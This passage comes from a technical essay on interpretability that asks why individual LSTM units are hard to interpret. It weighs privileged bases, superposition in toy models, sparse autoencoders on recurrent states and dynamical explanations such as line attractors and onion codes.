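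In general, a rotation Q is compatible with the forget gates only if Q diag(f) Qᵀ is diagonal for every setting of the gates f. When all the gates have different values, only reorderings and sign flips meet that condition. The squashing functions restrict Q further. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which linear maps can pass through each of several such functions, and for σ, the function in the LSTM's gates, only reorderings can.

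The units of an LSTM are therefore a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. Transformers differ because each layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that in an idealised transformer one can mix the stream's coordinates in any reversible way and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same function. An LSTM also adds to its cell state at every step, but its forget gates multiply each entry separately, which removes this freedom. In practice, the coordinates tend to become special even in transformers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that researchers attribute this to Adam, a training method that treats each weight separately and is also common for LSTMs.

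Arbitrary axes can't be the whole explanation for LSTMs, because they wouldn't produce the quotation units. In the randomly rotated layer of 512 features, no unit would come close to switching cleanly at quotation marks. A much stronger feature could show up clearly in one unit of a rotated layer, but it would also be visible in many others.

### Spread features are cheap to read but costly to store separately

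A privileged basis makes some features more likely to align with units, but the network can still use distributed codes. Every gate, every candidate and the prediction depend on a weighted sum of all the units' outputs, so the network can read a feature along any direction.

Several units with weaker outputs could replace the hand-built quotation unit without changing the effect on its input gate. That unit outputs 0.76 inside a quotation, and the gate multiplies this value by a weight of −24, which contributes about −18 to the gate's sum. If 16 units each output 0.19 instead, and each has a weight of −6, the contribution is the same. The sum of the squared weights is also the same (576), so a training penalty on large weights would not favour the single unit.

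A weighted sum can't read every distributed code, however. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that has one unit for each letter in each position and must accept "wig" and "leg" but reject "weg" and "lig". The two words together contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so with any weights, the totals for the words add up to the same number as the totals for the non-words. The words therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the non-words are both below it. An LSTM's gates can easily read a feature spread across units only if it lies along a direction, as in the rotation example.

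Storing the feature is harder than reading it. All 16 units have to take in the new value and drop the old one at the right moment. If they also hold a share of some other feature, such as being inside brackets, closing their forget gates at a quotation mark erases part of that feature too. The network can write the missing part back, because the candidate also depends on all the units. But it has to compute this correction every time, and small errors could build up over a long passage.

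The problem does not arise for features that appear and disappear together. If a group of units always has the same gate values, the gates multiply every unit in the group by the same numbers, so a rotation within the group does not interfere with the gating. The only remaining obstacle is tanh, which barely changes small values (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997). An LSTM could therefore align some features with single units and represent others along nearly arbitrary directions within groups of units whose gates change together. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was open or closed, but not how often the gates of different units changed together, so we can't tell from their statistics whether such groups exist.

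If this reasoning is right, features that a network has to hold for a long time and drop at a precise moment should tend to get their own units, while features that it rewrites at almost every step can be spread across units with little harm. That would fit what people found by inspection: the clearest units track quotations, brackets, comments and position in the line, while most of the larger LSTM's advantage on *War and Peace* came from short-range patterns of spelling and wording. But this is an inference from the equations and still needs to be tested.

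### Testing the units against rotated axes

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a suitable test on 12 language models. Most were transformers, but three were versions of Mamba, which carries a state forward through the text as an LSTM does. None was an LSTM. The researchers chose a set of targets and found the unit that best matched each one on some of the data. They then measured the correlation between unit and target on the rest. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activity, and again after searching for the rotation that gave the best match.

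When the targets were the units of another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. When the targets were brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Rotation also weakened the match with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. In nearly every comparison, the original units did better than random axes but worse than the best rotation, and de Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical".

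The evidence from these models supports the first explanation fairly well. Most of the match between two models remains after a random rotation, so on average a unit is only slightly better than a random direction. But if 5% of the units in a layer matched a feature almost perfectly and the rest were no better than random directions, the average would rise only a little. Karpathy described roughly this situation, so a test on LSTMs should report the result for each feature as well as the average.

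Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would record c and h for every unit over a long text with labels for quotations, brackets, position in the line, word endings and common spelling patterns. For each feature, the researcher would pick the best unit on half of the text and calculate its AUC on the other half, then do the same for many random rotations and for the best rotation found. The researcher would rotate only the recorded numbers, so the LSTM would not change. Putting all the units on the same scale first would be sensible, because a few units with large values could otherwise dominate every rotated axis.

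If the trained units did no better than the rotated ones, the axes would be arbitrary in practice, even though the equations favour them. If the units did as well as the best rotation on every feature, those features would not lie along directions that the units miss, and something else would have to explain why the remaining units are hard to interpret. A mixed result seems most likely. If the argument about storage is correct, the trained units should have a large advantage for quotations and brackets and a small one for spelling patterns.

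A second experiment could test whether the separate gates are responsible, much as Godfrey and colleagues tested the ReLU by removing it. The researcher would train an LSTM whose units all share one forget gate, one input gate and one output gate, then repeat the comparison. This network would probably make worse predictions, so the comparison would have to use features that both networks still track. If its units lost their advantage over rotated axes for those features, the separate gates would be the likely reason an ordinary LSTM has quotation units.

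## Second explanation: the network stores more features than it has units

A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has units. A layer of 512 units has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more than 512 features, some of their directions must overlap. Some units must then respond to several features, and no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

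In a large layer, two features usually interfere with each other only slightly. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, so reading one feature picks up only about 4% of another active feature. If 25 others are active, the errors partly cancel and total about 0.22. If 400 are active, they total about 0.9, almost as much as the feature itself, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

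### A network that has to compress

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a small network to squeeze n features into m units, with m smaller than n, and then to restore them:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

L  = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²
```

Column i of W is the direction along which the network stores feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance I_i sets how heavily an error in feature i counts towards the loss L. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves the predictions a lot.

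One version had 20 features and 5 units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and did not store the other 15. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important kept their own directions longest.

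A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however sparse they were. In a linear network, the error from overlap always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active.

### Three features in two units

The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. The best the network can do is to point the features 120 degrees apart:

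```
w1 = (1, 0)     w2 = (−1/2, √3/2)     w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)
```

The product of any two of these vectors is −1/2, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. With b = 0, the network gives these results:

| Active features | h | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
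| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A network can store three features in two units so that it exactly recovers a feature that is active alone. If two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, the units look the same as when none are. Someone inspecting the units would find that the first responds to every feature and that the second rises for one feature and falls for another.

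The triangle has a lower expected error than storing only two features when the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, all three are equally important, and each is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses p for the third has an expected squared error of p − p². The triangle's expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is smaller whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 12 times smaller (0.0039 against 0.0475). At p = 0.5, the triangle's error is more than twice the other network's.

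If the third feature is less important than the other two, storing it is worthwhile only when the benefit outweighs the interference it causes them. At p = 0.05, the triangle is still worthwhile if the third feature has more than about 6% of the others' importance. At p = 0.2, the threshold is about 35%. Elhage and colleagues found abrupt transitions of this kind when they trained networks with two features and one unit. Small changes in sparsity or importance could switch a feature from being ignored to sharing the unit, or from sharing the unit to having it to itself.

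How much a layer can store also depends on how the rest of the network reads it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) then produces the same two unit values as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). (A similar ambiguity causes the "superposition catastrophe", part of the fourth explanation.) But if at most two colours are active, the unit values determine them uniquely. So in the third row of the table the information is intact, and the half-strength result is a failure of the readout.

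For larger layers, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many features can be active at once if a weighted sum and a threshold are to identify them. With d units and n features, the limit is of the order of √d if the readout has to work for every combination of active features, and d/log n if it only has to work for nearly every random combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder can handle more active features if it searches for a small set that accounts for the whole state. An LSTM's gates can't run such a search within a step, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues' stricter limits seem more relevant to them.

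### What the toy model predicts for an LSTM

The network in these experiments has no privileged basis, because one can rotate h freely if W rotates with it. To create a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the units themselves and trained networks with ten features and five units. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the best. When features were active often, many units each represented a single feature. As features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. In the sparsest networks, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, every unit helps to represent four features.

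This gives superposition an advantage over the idea that the axes are arbitrary, because superposition can produce a few clean units and many unclear ones in the same layer. In a novel, being inside a quotation is common and matters for predicting the closing mark, so it could have its own unit, while a spelling pattern that appears once in a thousand characters would have to share one with other features. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that the added ReLU doesn't help their network, which bypasses it when possible, so it's unclear how far the result applies to real networks.

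The storage argument from the first explanation also predicts clean units for quotations, but because quotations last a long time, not because they are common. A rare feature that lasts a long time would distinguish the two explanations. For example, suppose an LSTM is trained on many books that each have a few long footnotes. It should have a footnote unit if storage matters more, whereas the footnote feature should share its units with other features if frequency matters more.

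The toy models also suggest which features will share a unit. They tended to assign opposite directions to features that never occur together, and perpendicular directions to features that do. A polysemantic LSTM unit should therefore combine features that rarely occur together, such as web addresses and dialogue. Random combinations would count against this explanation.

Widening the layer does not necessarily make its units easier to interpret. In toy models with far more features than units, doubling the number of units doubled the number of features stored, so the number of features per unit stayed the same. In Karpathy and colleagues' larger LSTM, the extra units may likewise have let the network store more short-range patterns without making any unit clearer.

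An LSTM has no ReLU, but its gates can also filter out interference. Suppose the hand-built quotation unit received a constant interference of 0.1 on the input that signals a quotation mark. On an ordinary character, its input gate would rise from 0.0003 to only 0.0017. Its forget gate would fall only from 0.9997 to 0.9983, but the unit multiplies its stored value by the forget gate's value at every step, so after 230 characters the stored value would be 0.68 instead of 0.92. Interference that hardly matters in a single step can therefore damage a long memory, which is another reason for an LSTM to keep long-lasting features apart. The toy model can't show this effect because it has no time steps.

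### Fitting a sequence into a fixed vector

An LSTM's state stays the same size however much text it has read. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked out how much a recurrent network can remember if it adds every item to a single vector. They gave each of D possible symbols its own random vector φ of N numbers. At every step, the network rotates its state and adds the vector for the new symbol:

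```
x(m) = U x(m−1) + φ(symbol m)
```

The rotation U serves as a time stamp, and in one version it just shuffles the units. To recall the symbol from K steps ago, one undoes K rotations and finds the symbol whose vector best matches the result. All the other symbols in the state act as noise. For M stored symbols, the ratio of signal to noise is

```
s = √(N/M)
```

so what matters is the number of units per stored symbol. The age of a symbol makes no difference in this network.

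Frady and colleagues found that such a network can retain at most about half a bit per unit. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per unit. A network of 512 units could then retain about 200 bits, the information in about 43 random characters. It reaches this maximum by storing more than 43 characters and recalling many of them incorrectly. If it has to recall each character with 99% accuracy, it can store only about 23 by their formula.

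The theory assumes random, independent vectors, linear units and a recurrence that preserves the size of what it stores. It also assumes that every symbol is equally likely. An LSTM breaks all of these assumptions, since its gates respond to the input, its units are nonlinear and its text is far from random. Frady and colleagues extended the theory to networks that shrink their state by a factor λ at each step. In a network that has been running for a long time, the signal from K steps ago then has the strength

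```
s(K) = λ^K √(N(1 − λ²))
```

so old symbols fade and make room for new ones. Units with a tanh have a similar effect. An LSTM's forget gates also make old content fade, but they can wait for a particular character.

With random vectors, every unit takes part in storing every symbol, so a person inspecting the units would find none that stands for a single symbol. When Frady and colleagues let a network of 1,000 linear units learn its own vectors, keeping U fixed, the learned vectors did no better than random ones, and too much training could make them worse.

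A network could instead store recent symbols separately, by giving each one its own block of units, writing it there in binary, and shifting the contents of every block along at each step. At one bit per unit and five bits per character, 512 units could store 102 characters perfectly, and each unit would concern one position in the recent text. But a little noise ruins this scheme, while superposition degrades gradually as noise increases. So a shortage of space is not enough to explain why a network would mix its items, and robustness to noise may be just as important.

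A language model also doesn't need to store everything in its input. It can track whether a quotation is open with one bit, even if the quotation began 200 characters ago. The capacity theory is most relevant to whatever part of an LSTM's state keeps a record of recent text, where many similar items have to share the same units.

### Other reasons for a unit to have several jobs

Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, though researchers often take them as evidence of it. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three other causes. The simplest is the rotation from the first explanation, where the network has enough units for its features but the features don't line up with the units.

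A network may also mix features because a calculation requires it. To multiply two numbers, for example, a network can use the identity

```
xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4
```

and approximate each square with a few units. Some of those units will respond when either x or y is large. Anyone who takes x and y to be the features will call these units polysemantic, even though the layer has plenty of room for both. An LSTM can multiply with its gates, so it has less need of this particular trick, but other calculations could mix features in the same way.

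The second alternative is a nonlinear code, such as one where different strengths of activity along the same direction have different meanings, as in the third explanation. The third alternative is a code with no features, in which the network looks up memorised answers from what is effectively a binary pattern. The known examples need extremely large or small weights, which training is unlikely to produce.

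Units can also become polysemantic by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can leave some units polysemantic even when there are more units than features. Before training, two unrelated features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same unit, and training can then strengthen both. As a rough estimate, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 512 units, about 10 pairs of features would share a unit, though more than 400 units would be free.

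Widening the layer to get clearer units would reduce chance collisions between features, but if superposition is the cause, the network might use the extra units to store more features. Retraining the network from different starting weights should also change which features collide by chance. Under superposition, the same features should share a unit more consistently across runs, because the pairings depend partly on which features occur together.

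Stronger evidence would come from counting features. Shi and colleagues define superposition as a state in which the features' directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer of 512 LSTM units meets this definition with more features than units, a researcher would have to recover at least 513 features. None of the LSTM studies described so far counted a layer's features. Any of these causes could have made most units take part in several decisions, as Galstyan and Khachatrian found. The essay on polysemanticity still concludes that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity seen in practice, and that seems a reasonable guess for LSTMs as well.

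### Recovering the features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features in superposition, its units are the wrong things to inspect. A sparse autoencoder tries to find the features instead. It is a second network, trained on the activity of the first, with a middle layer that is usually much wider than the layer under study. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first studies to apply it to language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

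```
f_i  = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)                 encoder
x̂    = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i                 decoder

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖
```

Here x is the layer's activity. The encoder computes a strength f_i for each candidate feature, and the decoder approximates x by adding up the features' directions d_i, scaled by these strengths. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each state from only a few. This penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

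In the example with three features and two units, most states lie along one of three lines if each feature is rarely active. An autoencoder with three candidate features could learn those lines from the unit values alone. Learning them would be much harder if all three features were usually active, because the states would then fill the plane.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or part of a word), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. But in the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues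 state that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features reflect what the model computes.

### The nearest test in a recurrent model

No study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the state of an LSTM. The nearest evidence comes from *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), which studied newer recurrent language models whose state is a table of numbers instead of an LSTM's single list. In one of these designs, Gated DeltaNet, each token updates the state by adding a table formed by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. An ordinary autoencoder could learn to rebuild the state, but its features would be arbitrary tables that might mix several of these updates.

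Young therefore restricted each learned feature, or "atom", to a table of the same form as the model's own updates. This also reduced the number of values needed to describe an atom from 16,384 to 256. He trained the autoencoder on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that contains Gated DeltaNet layers, recorded while the model processed 5,000 passages of web text. In the part of the model he studied most closely, 316 of 2,048 atoms were active on new text. One responded to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another to pieces of names that the text had just introduced.

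To find out whether the atoms matter to the model, Young removed a single update, put the most active atom in its place and let the model continue. He compared the result with what happened when he simply deleted the update. The atom kept the model's predictions closer to the original in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. In the layer he examined most, the typical disturbance to the predictions was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with the deletion and 2.02 with a random atom. (These figures are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.)

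Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, and a disturbance of 0.40 shows that the atom is an imperfect substitute. The random atoms make the result more convincing because they show that the atom's direction matters, not just the fact that something was put back.

The results in other models were mixed. In Mamba-2, the atoms did better than deletion in 88.1% of 2,500 cases. In RWKV-7, another recurrent design, the rate was 45%, and in a larger Qwen model it was 48%, about what chance would give. The autoencoder for the larger Qwen model reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the small model, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features.

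Of these models, Mamba-2 is probably the best guide to an LSTM, because Young treats its updates as acting on each entry of its state separately. Replacing updates worked in Mamba-2, but editing its state to steer the model's text had no effect. In Gated DeltaNet, a similar edit raised the share of continuations containing the chosen words from 33.3% to 100%, for words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th.

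### Do different runs find the same features?

If a network has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. In Young's experiments, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match when he retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, although the number of atoms of each general type was stable.

The problem also occurs outside recurrent models. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starts and got substantially different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features from an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens closely matched those of one trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Autoencoders trained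 on much less data already had reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token version.

More data helps, but a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that another run would find the same features. Readable features aren't a guarantee either. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and that these scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. An autoencoder may also split one feature of the network into several, a known failure that would inflate any count of features and make superposition look more extensive than it is.

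According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction. These features also cluster in small groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. On a less pessimistic reading, the autoencoders may therefore agree on the group and disagree only on which axes to draw inside it. In an LSTM, units whose gates always change together could form groups like that, as the first explanation suggested. Even a perfect autoencoder might then find no single true list of features in such a group.

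Investigating this in an LSTM would take little compute, because a layer of 512 units is tiny by current standards. A researcher could train dozens of autoencoders on the same cell states, keep only the features that recur, and check them against labelled quotations, brackets and spelling patterns. Repeating the procedure on an LSTM with random, untrained weights would show how many recurring features come from the text and the architecture alone. If the trained LSTM had well over 512 recurring features, and changing them altered its predictions in the expected way, that would be much stronger evidence for superposition than the existence of polysemantic units.

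## Third explanation: meaning lies in how the whole state moves

The first two explanations concern the state at a single moment, but a recurrent network is also a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through space one step at a time. In an LSTM, that point is the layer's state, and each new character or word moves it. A single unit may look meaningless because it is only one coordinate of the moving point.

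*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. When the researchers plotted all the units of an LSTM as it read a review, the individual traces looked inscrutable, but the state as a whole moved in a simple way.

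### Fixed points and a running total

If F is the network's update, then h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). For an LSTM, the state must include both h and c. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is zero. A slow point is a state that barely changes, and researchers usually treat fixed and slow points alike.

Near a fixed point, a small displacement Δh follows an approximately linear rule:

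```
Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + B x(t)

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

The recurrent Jacobian, J, gives how much a small change in each unit now would change every unit at the next step. The matrix B gives the same for a small change in each input. A displacement along an eigenvector of J only grows or shrinks, by a factor λ at each step. If it shrinks, the time constant τ is the number of steps it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size.

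Suppose λ is 1 along one direction and well below 1 along all the others. The fixed points then form a line, called a line attractor. The state quickly returns to this line when pushed off it, but can rest anywhere along it. A line attractor can store a running total because each relevant input moves the state some distance along the line and the state stays there.

Two units are enough for an example:

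```
J = | 0.75  0.25 |       "good" adds        ( 3, −1)
    | 0.25  0.75 |       "bad" adds         ( 1, −3)
                         neutral words add  (−2,  2)
```

Along the diagonal (1, 1), λ is 1. Along the other diagonal (1, −1), λ is 0.5, so movement in that direction halves at every step. The average of the two units is the number of good words minus the number of bad ones:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Average |
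|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1 |
| food | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| bad | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| room | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| good | 2.38 | −0.38 | 1 |

Both "good" and "bad" make unit 1 jump up and unit 2 drop. Unit 1 is at 0 when the total is 1 and at 1.5 when the total is 0, so nobody could read the total from it. If no more words arrive, both units settle at 1.

A linear probe would find this total easily because it lies along a direction, as in the first explanation. The dynamics also help explain why the units look so busy, since much of their movement is along directions in which changes fade within a few steps.

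### Classifiers that count good and bad words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update-gate networks on three sets of reviews: 500,000 from Yelp, 50,000 from the film site IMDB, and 11,855 single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For their main example, the LSTM trained on Yelp, they recorded its states over 1,000 test reviews and found that two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance. Before training, the states were spread over many more dimensions.

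They then searched for fixed points by minimising the average squared change that one step with zero input would cause:

```
q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²
```

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) credits Sussillo and Barak with introducing this kind of search. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from many states that the LSTM had visited and kept the points where q fell below 10^−8, so that a typical unit would change by less than 0.0001 in one step. The roughly 500 points they found lay close to a one-dimensional curve, which ran in the same direction as the weights that turn the final state into a verdict.

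The slowest direction at these points had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest direction would retain about 84% of what the first word contributed, and the next two about 17%. Positive words pushed the state one way along the slowest direction, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network is mostly counting positive and negative words. They found the same mechanism in nearly every combination of network and dataset.

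The test accuracies show how little more the task requires. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order entirely, did almost as well as the recurrent networks and beat all of them on IMDB:

| Reviews | Bag of words | Simple | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

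The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

The study also does not establish that the total is as hard to read from individual units as in the two-unit example, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not measure how closely each unit tracks it. If two or three components account for 90% of the variance, the most active units must largely follow mixtures of the same few quantities, so I expect many of them to correlate with the running total. A running total can also have its own unit, as in an LSTM language model with a well-known sentiment unit. By the storage argument from the first explanation, the study's network should spread its total across units, because it never has to erase the total partway through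 a review.

### Words that change how later words count

Simple counting cannot handle "not good". In the linear approximation the effects of words add up, so "not" could lower the total but not reverse the effect of "good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) investigates how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews handles such phrases. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, close to that of the bag-of-words model, so most of the GRU's advantage over that model came from word order.

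Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for those that most changed the GRU's response to what came next. The list included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These words push the state off the line attractor, and it takes 5 to 10 steps to return. During that time, the same input moves the state differently. After "not", a positive word makes the predicted sentiment lower than it usually would, and a negative word makes it higher. Adding effects of this kind to the bag-of-words model recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over it.

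Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where these words sent the state. But those directions did not show up in the top two principal components of the GRU's overall activity. A direction in which the state moves only briefly contributes little variance, so a summary that keeps only the largest components can omit a direction that is necessary for the network's computation.

The sideways displacement is a better argument for the dynamical view than the running total is, because it changes the effect of the next few words. A linear probe might well detect the displacement as a static feature, "a negation came recently", but that label would leave out its effect on later words.

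### Several totals in the same units

Sorting texts into more than two categories requires more than one running total. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) found that networks sorting news into three topics keep two totals, because only the relative scores of the topics matter. The fixed points form a rough triangle with one topic at each corner. In general, networks use N − 1 dimensions for N unordered categories, and the LSTMs tested followed the same pattern as the GRUs.

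Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked at what several totals do to individual units. They trained networks of 1,000 units without gates to add up two, three or four separate streams of numbers, with older numbers counting slightly less. In the version with ReLU units and two totals y1 and y2, each unit computed

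```
h_i = ReLU(s_i1 y1 + s_i2 y2)
```

with its own pair of weights. If we plot each pair as an arrow, the arrows pointed in all directions about equally often, so most units responded to a mixture of the two totals. Anyone watching such a unit would see it switch on at a high value of y1 on one occasion and stay off at the same value on another, because y2 had changed.

Random mixing still leaves some units that look clean when there are few totals. If the arrows are spread evenly, about 22% lie within 10 degrees of a single total when there are two totals, about 5% when there are three, and about 1% when there are four. With dozens of totals, practically none would, so neither random mixing nor arbitrary axes can explain the quotation units.

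Fanthomme and Monasson also found what causes the mixing. In their standard networks, every input and output connects to all the units. When they restricted each stream's input and output to its own group of units, the network split into separate parts, the mixing disappeared, and performance did not change significantly. They suggest that networks usually mix because mixed solutions far outnumber pure ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a mixed one. The inputs and outputs of an LSTM language model also connect to every unit, so this is a plausible reason for many of its unclear units.

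However, the result depends on the type of unit. With sigmoid units, which level off at high and low values, the arrows clustered around the individual totals. An LSTM's gates are sigmoid and its tanh also levels off, so it may mix the totals less than the ReLU networks did. Its separate forget gates are another reason to expect less mixing.

### A code that no direction can isolate

All the totals above lie along directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that works differently. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, the network receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

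A single unit can illustrate the code. Let the letter a be +1 and b be −1, and let the unit store three letters at shrinking strengths:

```
h = x1 + 0.4 x2 + 0.16 x3
```

| Letters | h | Letters | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1.56 | baa | −0.44 |
| aab | 1.24 | bab | −0.76 |
| aba | 0.76 | bba | −1.24 |
| abb | 0.44 | bbb | −1.56 |

All eight sequences have different values, so the unit stores the whole sequence. The sign of h gives the first letter. But no threshold on h separates the sequences by their second letter, because from the highest h to the lowest, the second letters run a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b. To get the second letter, the network has to subtract the first letter's contribution. For example, h = 0.44 is positive, so the first letter is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is b. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also b.

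Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. In their GRUs, each symbol is represented by a vector in the space of all units. The symbol determines the vector's direction, and its position in the sequence determines the magnitude. The gates of a 64-unit GRU closed gradually and together as it processed the sequence, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

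To test the idea, the researchers edited the stored state and checked whether the GRU then repeated the sequence with the intended change. For one edit, they assumed that each position has its own set of directions and swapped what was stored along those directions. For the other, they assumed an onion-like state, in which each position is stored at its own scale, and added the difference between the new symbol and the old one at that position's scale.

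| Units in the GRU | Separate directions | Onion |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit works even in the largest networks, which do have separate directions, so its success alone would prove little. The stronger evidence is that the alternatives fail in small networks. Giving each pair of neighbouring symbols its own directions worked for the 256-unit GRUs (97%) but not for those with 48 or 64 units (1%). On the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences, while a probe that removed symbols one by one recovered 97%.

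A shortage of units is one cause, but the code also depends on how the network will later read its memory. Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating. These GRUs could not peel, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences. Someone who studied only the stored states could miss this dependence.

Units in the 1,024-unit GRUs were much easier to understand. Their gates closed sharply and at different times, so particular units kept the symbol from a particular position. Larger size made the units in these networks clearer, whereas the toy models of superposition mostly used extra room to store more features.

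*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) later reported a related code in an LSTM with 128 encoder units that had learned to repeat English words, given as sequences of speech sounds. Each sound's contribution to the state shrank with its position in the word, as in an onion code, but its direction also rotated gradually. Edits that assumed a plain onion code produced the intended result 63% of the time for invented words and 90% for real ones. Including the rotation raised these figures to 72% and 93%. Swapping a separate set of directions for each position worked 0% and 10% of the time. The code lies somewhere between an onion and a linear code, because enough rotation gives distant positions nearly separate directions. These results come from a single network.

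### From small tasks to language models

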